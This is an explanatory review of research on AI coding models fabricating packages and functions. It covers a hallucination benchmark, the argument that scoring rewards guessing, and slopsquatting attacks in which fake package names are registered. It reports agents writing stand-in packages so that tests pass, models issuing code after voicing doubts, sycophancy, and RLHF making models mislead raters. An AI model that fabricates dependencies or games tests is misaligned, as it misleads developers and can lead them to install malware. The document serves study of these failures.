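The researchers wrote the requests by hand for six programming languages and added a short note to each explaining what was wrong with it. Of the 270 requests, 118 ask for something theoretically impossible, such as using a fixed amount of memory to count exactly how many different items appear in a data stream. Roughly 100 name something plausible that doesn't exist, such as the npm package `express-fastrouter` or an invented compiler setting. The rest include misspelled names of real packages and textbook problems with a twist.

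A model could do well on such a test by refusing everything, so the researchers added 91 control requests that have a solution. Each makes a small change to an impossible request, for instance by replacing an invented Rust crate with a real one.

Each model answered every request once, for a total of 6,137 answers. Claude Opus 4.6 then sorted them, using the notes as a guide. It counted an answer as a fabrication if the code relied on something that doesn't exist or claimed to do something impossible, even if the model had pointed out the problem first. If the model corrected a misspelled name and used the real package, the answer counted as correct.

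One of the researchers also labelled 138 answers by hand, and Claude agreed with 94% of the labels. The team reviewed every disagreement before finalizing the labels, which may have raised the agreement rate. Most of the eight remaining disagreements involved answers that used a real package but invented part of it, such as the method `Jose.JWS.sign` in the package `jose`. The judging is therefore least certain for fabricated functions.

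### Instructions for a package that nobody wrote

In one request, a user on a deadline needs the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite` to load environment variables, which are settings such as passwords that a program can read from a file. This is the made-up package that all but one of the models accepted. DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model in the study with 671 billion parameters, gave complete instructions:

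1. It began with the command `npm install dotenv-vault-lite`.
2. It showed a line of code that loads the package and calls a function named `config`.
3. In a longer example, it passed `config` three options: `path`, `encoding` and `debug`.
4. It added a version for TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript.
5. It finished with a security tip, which was never to put the settings file under version control.

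The model had a good template in `dotenv`, a popular npm package that does the same job, has a function called `config` and accepts the same three options. In the longer example, the model stores the made-up package in a variable called `dotenv`. If the user deleted `-vault-lite` wherever it appears, the code would probably work.

So the user supplied the false name, and the model seems to have filled in the rest from a real library with a similar name. This is interpolation, but it doesn't show what developers lack, because `dotenv` already does what the user wanted.

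MiniMax-M3 had the lowest fabrication rate in the study, but its answer to another request is more worrying. Asked how to use the non-existent package `@secure-io/sanitize` to clean up HTML from users, it described the package as a lightweight library from Microsoft. A developer who believes this description has less reason to look the package up.

### Accepting a name and inventing one

DeepSeek V3.2 accepted the false name in all 22 of Dasu and colleagues' requests for non-existent npm packages and Rust crates. When Churilov gave the same model ordinary requests, only 4.8% of its package mentions were fabricated. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts requests and the second counts package mentions, and because Dasu and colleagues chose their names to deceive. But a model that rarely fabricates packages can evidently still accept nearly all the false names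 in users' requests.

The benchmark therefore measures whether models accept things that don't exist much more than whether they invent them. A model that accepts `dotenv-vault-lite` does have to make up its functions and options, but the researchers didn't count those, so the results contain no rate of fabricated functions.

### Which requests models accepted

Across all 17 models, 54% of answers to impossible requests were fabrications and 31% were refusals. In the other 15%, the model gave a sound answer without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled name. Fabrication rates ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B.

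The rates also depended heavily on what the request named:

| Non-existent thing in the request | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm package (JavaScript) | 94% | 87% |
| Rust crate | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| Python package | 63% | 50% |
| Java API | 33% | 15% |

Registry size can't fully explain how often models accept false package names. An unfamiliar npm name is fairly likely to exist, because the registry has millions of packages. But models accepted more false names for Rust than for Python, even though Rust's registry is much smaller. The npm and Rust rates are based on only 12 and 10 names, respectively.

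When a request misspelled the name of a real package, the fabrication rate was only 14%. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models catch suspicious names and accept ordinary ones. That may be true, but a model can also correct a misspelling without detecting it. If it writes the name it has seen most often, it will produce the real package, and the answer will count as correct. The invented name `dotenv-vault-lite` isn't close enough to a real one for this to happen. Interpolation could therefore produce both the low rate for misspellings and the high rate for invented names.

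Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, got a very different result with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it ten requests for invented Python packages, and it used only one of the names as given, mostly substituting real packages. Ten requests are too few to establish a rate, and the studies also score substitutions differently. Dasu and colleagues count quietly replacing a fictional package with a real one as a fabrication, because the user never learns that the requested package doesn't exist.

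Accepting an unfamiliar name isn't unreasonable, since most packages that users mention are real. A human programmer couldn't tell from memory whether `dotenv-vault-lite` exists either, but would probably admit to not knowing it rather than make up a list of its options.

The models wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 control requests, which shows that they weren't overcautious. But the controls don't seem to have included many real packages that are rarely used. A model that learned to reject every unfamiliar name would do better on this benchmark, but it would also give users of obscure packages false warnings that the controls would mostly miss.

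### Larger models know more theorems

Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities but only somewhat better on things that merely don't exist:

| Model size (parameters) | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible non-existent things | npm packages and Rust crates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

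This makes sense, because textbooks and lecture notes repeatedly explain that certain problems have no solution, and a larger model can retain more of that. Hardly anyone writes that a particular package doesn't exist. To reject `dotenv-vault-lite`, a model would have to infer that it doesn't exist from never having read about it, but the model hasn't read about many real packages either.

The groups differ in age and compression as well as size. The four smallest models are also the oldest, dating from 2023 and 2024. The researchers ran every model up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form that can reduce its accuracy, and ran the larger ones uncompressed. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a better comparison because they differ mainly in size, although only the smaller one ran compressed. The 120-billion-parameter version fabricated on 26% of theoretical impossibilities, compared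 with 30% for the 20-billion version. On plausible non-existent things, the rates were 80% for the larger model and 79% for the smaller.

MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, is the exception among the large models. Its rate on plausible non-existent things was 31%, about half the average for its group. It is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on 28 of its 361 requests it reached the output limit before answering. Eight of those 28 were solvable controls. With eight times the output limit, it finished 23 of the 28.

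But reasoning doesn't always help. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, another reasoning model, fabricated on 68% of the impossible requests. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an older model of the same size that doesn't reason first, fabricated on 37%.

### Warnings followed by code

In 19% of the fabrications, the model wrote the code after stating that the thing might not exist or that the task might be impossible. Dasu and colleagues call this hedged compliance. It is the study's best evidence that rewarding apparent helpfulness contributes to fabrication, because ignorance alone can't explain why a model would provide code it has just cast doubt on.

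Better models were more likely to include a warning when they fabricated something. The three models with the lowest fabrication rates did so 29% of the time, compared with only 4% for the two oldest models. Across all 17 models, the trend was weak enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The researchers suggest that models first learn to notice a problem and only later learn to act on it.

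For packages, the evidence is weaker than the 19% implies. In a rough breakdown of the study's detailed results, about 13% of the fabrications came with a warning when the code installed, imported or called something that didn't exist. When the code used only real parts but the answer made a false claim about what it did, about 25% came with a warning, and most of those answers were responses to theoretical impossibilities. So a model was more likely to state doubts and write the code anyway when the request was theoretically impossible than when a package didn't exist.

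These percentages are also rough because Claude and the human labeller often disagreed about how a model had failed. They gave the same label to only 67% of the 42 answers that both considered fabrications. In two thirds of all fabrications, the model gave no warning. Some of those models may have had doubts they didn't express, but the simpler explanation is that they didn't know their answers were wrong.

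A medical study provides stronger evidence that models comply with requests that contradict their own knowledge. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) sent five leading models requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. The models had the knowledge to recognize the mistake but complied with up to 100% of the requests. They rejected far more when the prompt explicitly allowed rejection and encouraged them to recall the facts first. The models are now old, but the experiment distinguishes compliance from lack of knowledge, which the coding benchmark can't do because nobody checked beforehand what knowledge the 17 models had of each package.

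Newer coding agents also continue after learning that they can't succeed. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight frontier models programming tasks with an obstacle that only outside help could remove, such as a folder they weren't allowed to change. In nearly every run the agent collected enough evidence to recognize that it was blocked, yet in a third of runs it continued until its budget ran out. That share fell to 6.7% when agents had a tool for asking a human for help.

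*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) found something similar with packages. Agents that couldn't obtain a package they needed usually wrote a stand-in so that the tests would pass. When given a direct rule against this and a clear way to report the problem, two models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote no stand-ins in 16 runs. Since they stopped when they had an accepted way to do so, they must already have had much of the information they needed. But these agents had seen an installation fail, whereas a model answering from memory gets no such signal about `dotenv-vault-lite`.

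### Routine tasks and open questions

If models fabricate to please people, they should do it most when the user is under pressure. Dasu and colleagues wrapped each request in one of ten standard wordings, and the results don't fit that prediction:

| Wording of the request | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| A short example for internal documentation | 64% |
| Part of modernizing a service | 63% |
| "Here's a task", followed by the task | 61% |
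| The bare instruction | 58% |
| A tech lead asked for it | 56% |
| The user is on a deadline | 52% |
| The user and the model are programming as a pair | 50% |
| A question in the style of Stack Overflow | 49% |
| A quick question | 44% |
| The user is learning the language | 43% |

The deadline and the tech lead are in the middle. The researchers think the result depends on whether the request sounds like work somebody has already approved or like an open question. On this reading, models respond to how ordinary a request looks, and a tendency to please has little effect.

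The drug experiment supports part of this, because models were more likely to accept a fake name with a familiar ending. But a simpler division, between wordings that contain a question and those that don't, fits the table almost as well. Those with a question, including the one with the deadline ("Can you write it?"), range from 43% to 52%, while most of the others are at 56% or higher. "Here's a task" is near the top, though it doesn't sound especially routine.

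Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, has found the same difference. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) compared questions with other kinds of input in controlled experiments at the UK AI Security Institute. Models were more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and more so still when the user expressed conviction, according to the summary in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026). The high rates for instructions could therefore reflect sycophancy too.

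The tech lead's position in the table is also weaker evidence against people-pleasing than it seems. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a user's opinion can override what a model knows, whatever expertise the user claims. If authority makes little difference even to sycophantic models, mentioning a tech lead shouldn't have much effect here. The table does count against the idea that models give in mainly to pressure, but they could still tend to accept whatever a request assumes.

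The kind of text requested may also matter. Documentation almost never includes a warning that the package it describes doesn't exist, so a model writing in that style has little opportunity to give one. An answer to a learner usually includes some explanation, where a warning fits easily. This difference would produce the same ranking even if the model had no tendency to please anyone.

The study can't separate these readings, because each request appeared in only one wording. The gap between the documentation wording and the two lowest ones is 21 percentage points, with an error range of 8 to 34. Some of the gap may come from the requests themselves, which explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for the choice of model. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for the type of request. A better test would put every request into all ten wordings and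 pair each plausible name with a strange one.

### Closed models

Dasu and colleagues tested only open models, and nobody seems to have given the same list of non-existent packages to the leading closed ones. The nearest equivalent is BullshitBench, which Arena, a company that compares AI models, describes on its website as 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms. Forty are about software, according to Steel.dev's *Specialized agent benchmark*, and some of those mention plausible frameworks that don't exist.

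Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48% each, and GPT-4o mini 2%. Closed models weren't consistently better than open ones, since the open model Qwen 3.5 reached 78%. DeepSeek V3.2, which accepted every false npm and Rust name in the other study, reached 13%. More reasoning made several model families worse at spotting nonsense. Arena suggests that training for reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they are given.

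Three models judged the answers and agreed about 80% of the time. One of them was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also ranked first, so its ranking should be treated with some caution. However, its lead over the GPT and Gemini models is probably too large to be due to one judge's bias.

In a separate Anthropic test from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80% of false premises and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 57%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the company's report. That test wasn't specifically about code. Newer models don't always abstain more. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

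Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested GPT-5.5 and eight open models on tasks that were impossible because a necessary tool was missing. They had identified the necessary tools by running several models on each task and noting which tools every successful run used. GPT-5.5 failed to stop on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and the open models on 24–74%.

The open model gpt-oss 120B did almost as well as GPT-5.5, at 24.3%, though it had fabricated on 80% of the requests for plausible non-existent things in the other study. The two studies used different tasks and instructions. Cheng and colleagues told each model to decide whether the task was feasible before starting, and gave it a complete list of the available tools. A model writing code from memory has no complete list of npm packages, and users seldom ask it whether the package they want exists.

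## The guessing argument: does training reward an invented answer?

A model with no list of npm packages could still admit that it doesn't know whether `dotenv-vault-lite` exists. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why models so often answer anyway. It compares a model to a student in an exam where a blank scores the same as a wrong answer, so the student may as well guess. It also argues that learning to predict text produces false statements even if all the text is true. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument in *Nature* and adds experiments.

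### How true text leads to false names

This part of the argument concerns base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that can't tell valid statements from false ones will write false ones. The proof covers any kind of text, and function names are a convenient example.

Imagine a quiz on the functions of one library. Half the names come from real code, so common functions appear more often. The other half are random picks from all the plausible names that don't exist. Any language model can take this quiz if a name counts as "real" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false names. The model's score then sets a minimum for how often it writes something false:

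`err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ`

- `err` is the share of the model's output that is false.
- `m` is the share of the quiz that the model gets wrong.
- `|V|` is the number of valid names, and `|E|` the number of plausible but false ones.
- `δ` measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all names above the cut-off and how often those names occur in real code.

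Suppose the library has 100 real functions and there are 10,000 plausible false names, so the cut-off is 1 in 10,000. The model puts 600 of the false names, or 6%, above the cut-off. It also puts some rarely used real functions, which make up 10% of real calls, below the cut-off. The model therefore gets 6% of one half of the quiz wrong and 10% of the other, so `m` is 8%. If `δ` is 2%, at least 16 − 1 − 2 = 13% of the names it writes must be false.

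The 13% has two sources. The 600 false names each have a probability above 1 in 10,000, which adds up to at least 6%. Names below the cut-off account for 10% of real calls, so a model with a `δ` of 2% must give them at least 8%. Only 100 of those names are real functions, each with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, so together they get at most 1%. That leaves at least 7% for false names. The model has learned how often programmers use rare functions without learning which functions those are.

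`δ` is usually small in base models, because their training pushes probabilities towards real frequencies. A model could avoid all errors by answering from a fixed list and otherwise saying "I don't know", but it would be badly calibrated. Because such a model is possible, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The inequality also gives no information when false names are scarce. For example, the imaginary `media` library has nine real names and three gaps, so `|V|/|E|` is 3 and the minimum is below zero.

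Spracklen blamed some fabricated packages on dead ends, where a model has written the start of a name that matches no real package. Kalai and colleagues' result holds for any model that fits the distribution of language, whether or not it writes one token at a time, so it doesn't depend on dead ends, though they could add further errors.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. Kalai and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting with only such facts, a base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

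The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. The exact bound subtracts several corrections, one of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This correction lowers the bound by 12 percentage points for a million examples but only 1.5 for a hundred million.

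Function names are only partly arbitrary, unlike birthdays. The names in the `media` library follow a convention, and models learn such patterns well. But which functions the library lacks is arbitrary, and hardly anyone writes it down. A model that has learned the convention but not which functions are missing will write `save_audio`, so this part of the argument supports the interpolation explanation.

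The guessing argument also fits Jain and colleagues' finding that models did much worse on rare cloud functions than on common ones. It explains `np.linear_regression` less well, because NumPy is one of the most widely discussed libraries. Kalai and colleagues face the same difficulty with references to books and articles, which models often invent even though most publications are mentioned in several places. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, and the same could be true of function names.

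### Why guessing scores better

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. According to Kalai and colleagues, most benchmarks discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of a method name can expect 0.3 points if it writes the name and 0 if it abstains, and guessing still has the higher expected score at 1% confidence.

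If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so the model should abstain. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of `t`, the penalty has to be `t/(1 − t)`. A guess made with confidence `p` then has an expected score of `p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)`, which is zero when `p` equals `t` and positive when `p` is higher.

| Confidence needed (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
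|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with made-up facts. One of the nine, SWE-bench, contains 2,294 real software problems and scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a wrong fix.

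They propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can decide whether to guess. They tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with two OpenAI models:

| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
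| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models guess, they get about the same number of questions right, so their knowledge seems about equal. Yet GPT-5-mini normally abstains on 63% of questions and o4-mini on 3%, most likely because they were trained differently. GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong, since only about 9% of the extra answers it gave when told to guess were correct. o4-mini still scores higher on accuracy alone.

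Models still guess too much when they are told the penalty for a wrong answer. Four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But when the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

This confirms one prediction of the reward hypothesis, that models abstain more when the scoring gives credit for it. But the researchers changed the instructions, not the training, and SimpleQA contains no code. OpenAI also concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They influence which models and training methods a company chooses, but nobody has measured how strongly.

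### Human ratings and executed tests

Michael Pradel, one of the developers of De-Hallucinator, makes a similar point about code in Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*: "Models are trained to always say something." What they learn to write depends on who or what grades the answer. Suppose a user wants to remove the hiss from a recording, and the model can answer in three ways (all scores are invented):

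| Answer | Rating from someone who only reads the code | Average score from running tests |
|---|---|---|
| One neat call to a function that has a 30% chance of existing | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Twelve lines of real functions with an 80% chance of working | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "The library can't do this" | 0.2 | 0 |

The reader prefers the neat call, but only the twelve lines pass the tests. Training on tests should therefore make convenient fabrications rarer, because it can teach the model which functions exist. But tests are a form of right-or-wrong grading, so admitting that the function doesn't exist scores zero, the same as failing. This training gives the model no reason to admit when it doesn't know, and if the twelve-line version weren't possible, its best option would be to guess.

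Some evidence suggests that human ratings can reward code that only looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people will rate highly. After this training, people judged the model's programs incorrectly 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%, and were much more likely to accept wrong ones. The results don't show how many of those programs contained fabricated functions.

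Using another model as the judge solves the problem only if that model runs the code or looks up the names. In the Android study by Tileria and colleagues, half of the answers that GPT-5 mini flagged in Codestral's output used the library correctly. A model trained on these judgments would learn to avoid some real functions.

Researchers were already using test results for training in 2022 and 2023. *RLTF* (2023) sorts programs into those that pass, those that fail a test and those that crash or don't compile. It also traces some errors to a particular line, so the training can target that line. In Python, a call to a made-up method normally causes an AttributeError, one of the errors listed in the failure analysis of *CodeRL* (2022). A made-up call can still go undetected if no test runs the line it is on.

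### Fabrication before and after training

The most direct evidence would come from comparing how often a base model fabricates functions with how often its post-trained versions do, some trained on ratings and others on tests. No published study seems to have made this comparison, or to have measured fabricated functions before and after training on executed code.

The closest evidence for packages comes from *Importing Phantoms* (2025), in which Llama 3.1 70B named at least one fabricated package for 24.4% of JavaScript prompts and 25.9% of Python prompts. The rates for Nemotron-Llama-3.1 were 0.2% and 4.8%. If this is a retrained version of the same model, as the name suggests, further training can remove most fabricated packages. But the smaller Llama 3.1 8B also had lower rates than the 70B model, at 11.4% and 5.5%, so the rates may partly reflect how readily each model names packages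 at all.

There are better measurements for tools, the functions that an agent can call while it works. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, gave models 296 requests to use a named tool, such as `get_restaurant_address`, without providing any tools. They then trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on tasks that do require tools:

| Version | Made up the missing tool | Score on tool tasks |
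|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first, then call tools | 90.2% | 0.45 |

Fabrication also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on school-level maths problems, without tools, which suggests that the model wasn't just learning to call tools too often because tool calls were rewarded. They conclude that the increase is more closely associated with reasoning than with reinforcement learning itself. They may be right, but the model that reasoned first also improved much more on the tool tasks, so the two versions differ in how much they learned as well as how they learned it.

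Yin and colleagues then trained the worst version on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred answer used the tool if it was available and acknowledged that it was missing if it wasn't. The fabrication rate fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but the score on tool tasks dropped from 0.45 to 0.34. An instruction not to use tools that hadn't been provided only reduced the fabrication rate to 87.5%.

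Nvidia's experience suggests that this trade-off, which they describe as unavoidable, can be avoided. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), 50 steps of the same kind of training reduced made-up tool calls and improved results on every benchmark tested. Nvidia left this step out of the released model because reinforcement learning had worked about as well. So reinforcement learning can make this kind of fabrication more or less common, depending on how it is done.

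This is better evidence for the reward hypothesis than any study of code, but it may not apply to fabricated functions. An agent's prompt lists all its tools, so the agent doesn't have to remember which ones exist. The user also supplied the tool's name, as in the requests for `dotenv-vault-lite`.

### Does the model have a signal that it is unsure?

A model can abstain selectively only if something in it distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. Base models often have such a signal in their probabilities. Before reinforcement learning, the probability GPT-4 assigned to an answer on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often that answer was right. The match was worse afterwards, as a chart reprinted by Kalai and colleagues shows. Post-training can therefore weaken the signal.

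A model's probabilities also give some indication of whether code is valid. Jain and colleagues found that calls with low-probability names were more often invalid, and several models in the 2024 package study could recognize many fabricated names when asked.

Other researchers look for the signal in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally for each token. Yin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether their maths-trained model was giving a correct or a fabricated response. Its accuracy was highest in the later layers, at about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure may be too high, because the published formula seems to measure accuracy on the classifier's own training examples. *Structured but Silent* (2026) cites work by Healy and colleagues that also found warning signs of hallucination in hidden states when models choose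 tools.

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) examines how models represent whether a program is correct. That question is broader than whether a function exists, since most incorrect programs use only real functions. Researchers could adapt the method by comparing a model's hidden states just before it writes a rare real function with those just before it writes a fabricated one. They would need to match the names for familiarity, or a classifier trained on those states might only learn to recognize common names.

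### The likeliest name is not always the most convenient

The guessing argument explains why a model answers, but not which name it makes up. This is its biggest gap as an explanation of why fabricated functions tend to be ones developers wish existed. The inequality treats all false names alike, so `save_audio` counts the same as `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`.

If only correct answers score, the best guess is the name most likely to be real, however useful the others would be. A model unsure how to save a recording should write `save_audio` if it gives that name a 30% chance and `export_recording` 10%. Right-or-wrong grading therefore favours names that follow the library's conventions, as interpolation also predicts. Only ratings by people who don't run the code would give an extra advantage to functions that save the user work. If those ratings matter much, models trained mainly on them should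 invent more of these work-saving functions than models trained mainly on tests, even when both fabricate equally often.

Another objection is that fabrication has declined while most benchmarks have kept the same scoring. GPT-5.5, for example, made up far fewer PyTorch names than GPT-5 in Cipollone and colleagues' tests. This is consistent with the guessing argument, which is about what a model does when it is unsure. A model that knows more functions is unsure less often, so it would fabricate less even if its incentive to guess stayed the same. To find out whether that incentive has weakened, researchers would have to compare models on functions the models know equally poorly.

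The developer may also want the model to guess. Suppose a correct guess saves five minutes and a wrong one wastes one minute, because the program fails at once and the developer looks up the right name. On the penalty formula's scale, a wrong answer then loses 0.2 points, so guessing is worthwhile when the model's confidence is above about 17%. At 30% confidence, a guess saves an average of 0.8 minutes.

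Guessing a package name can be riskier, because a wrong name might install someone else's code. If one wrong guess in a thousand led to 100 hours of repairs, the average time lost to a wrong guess would rise from one minute to seven. The model should then answer only if it is at least 58% sure, and a guess at 30% confidence would lose the developer 3.4 minutes on average.

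## Slopsquatting: fabricated names registered by researchers and attackers

A wrong package name can do so much harm because a stranger can publish a package under it. Only Instant could add `tx.create` to its library, and the call failed until it did. But anyone with an email address can publish a missing package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov points out.

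Once somebody registers a fabricated package name, the developer no longer gets the installation error that would have warned them, and the package's code can run with the developer's access to files, passwords and company systems. A fabricated function mostly wastes time, as does a fabricated package name that outsiders can't register, such as `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`.

In a slopsquatting attack, someone publishes malware under a package name that models fabricate and waits for a person or an agent to install it on a model's advice. *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the word and Andrew Nesbitt, creator of the package index Ecosyste.ms, with popularizing it in April 2025. It combines "slop", slang for low-quality AI output, with "typosquatting", the older practice of registering misspelled versions of popular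 names. Nesbitt's definition, which Willison (2025) quotes, requires "a bad actor", so it excludes the two best-known cases, in which security researchers registered the names and published harmless packages.

### 30,000 downloads of an empty package

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that models kept recommending the command `pip install huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has a command-line tool called `huggingface-cli`, but it comes with the package `huggingface_hub`. The correct command is `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`, according to *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*.

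Lanyado published an empty package under the fabricated name. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (Willison, 2024) dates this to January 2024 and reports 30,000 downloads in the following three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and notes that the cause of the downloads is unclear.

Both numbers count downloads rather than people. Mirrors and security scanners download new packages automatically, and a company's build system may download the same package every time it runs. Lanyado tried to estimate the scanners' share of downloads by publishing a second empty package with a meaningless name. The comparison helps account for scanners, but it can't establish why everyone else downloaded `huggingface-cli`.

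Many of the people who installed `huggingface-cli` may never have asked a model. A developer who tries the `huggingface-cli` command from a tutorial and gets a "command not found" error could easily type `pip install huggingface-cli`. Others may have copied the install command from someone else's instructions. Alibaba had included it in the installation guide for its GraphTranslator project, according to a report by The Register reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Lanyado blames a model for Alibaba's mistake, but a person could have made the same guess. An equally natural name that models don't recommend would have been a better control than a meaningless one.

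The experiment shows that many people or machines will install a package with this name, but not how many of them do so because a model misled them. The name is also one that developers would guess. They already had the tool, though they might have wished for a simpler way to install it.

### One fabrication, 237 repositories

The origin of `react-codeshift`, the blend of `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, is much clearer. Eriksen traced the name to 47 model-written "skills", or instructions for coding agents, which somebody had added to a public project in a single update. At least two contained instructions to run `react-codeshift` with `npx`, which downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. They even included paths for files inside the package, modelled on the layout of real codemods.

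When Eriksen claimed the name on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories (project folders on GitHub) referred to it. All the references came from that one update. About 100 of the repositories are direct copies of the project that kept the file in its original place. One user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. The count therefore measures how readily people copy skills without checking them, and isn't evidence that models fabricate this name often.

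Eriksen's package got about 74 downloads on the first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. He says that a new package nobody uses typically gets 60–100 downloads on the first day, from mirrors and scanners, and none after that. He therefore attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills. He may well be right, but there were only 12 of these downloads, and a person following the same instructions would show up in the statistics the same way.

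Lanyado's 330 a day is far higher, even if scanners account for much of it. `huggingface-cli` is the name of a popular tool, whereas Eriksen found `react-codeshift` only in little-known projects.

People also refer to packages that don't exist. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes how the official documentation for a database library included instructions to run a package that nobody had published. So the name of a nonexistent package in a project's documentation doesn't prove that a model made it up.

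### How often strangers register fabricated names

Lanyado and Eriksen each chose a name they had seen repeatedly. Churilov instead checked what happened to all 2,282 names the five models of 2026 had fabricated. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of them, or 1.1%.

An accident also let Churilov test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. On 29 April 2026, he sent PyPI's security team and the security company Socket a list of the names that all five models had made up. The next day, the list ended up by mistake in his public code repository, where it stayed until November. Early versions of the paper had also included 13 of the 104 names that remain on the corrected list. The other 2,178 fabricated names never became public.

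People registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each group. Names that all five models produce may be unusually attractive anyway, so Churilov's main test compared them with names produced by exactly four, within groups of similar frequency and length. In that test, people had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 others.

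This doesn't mean that publishing a list is safe. The groups were so small that the test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%. However, none of the 87 names was registered, and Churilov calculates that this rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points with 95% confidence. An increase within that limit could still have tripled a rate of 1%.

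The test may be weaker still, because outsiders can't register every name. PyPI blocks some names, and organizations own others on npm. When PyPI and Socket reviewed the original list of 127, only 53 turned out to be open to outsiders. If the same share applies to the 87 names in the main test, only about 36 were really available. The table shows how likely it would then be to see no registrations at all, even if publication had an effect:

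| True chance that an available name gets registered | Chance of no registrations if all 87 were available | Chance of no registrations if 36 were available |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 70% |
| 2% | 17% | 48% |
| 3% | 7% | 33% |
| 5% | 1% | 16% |
| 10% | less than 0.1% | 2% |

Even if the true rate were 3%, a test of 36 available names would find no cases a third of the time. Few attackers may have seen the list. Churilov knows of 20 downloads of the archived copy and one public copy of the repository. A list that circulated among criminals could have a very different effect.

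### Who registered them, and why

At least one of the 25 registrations was malicious, since npm removed the package and published a malware record for it. Another was an empty package that its publisher described as a reservation. A third, the only published name that somebody registered, was also empty. Churilov didn't inspect the remaining 22.

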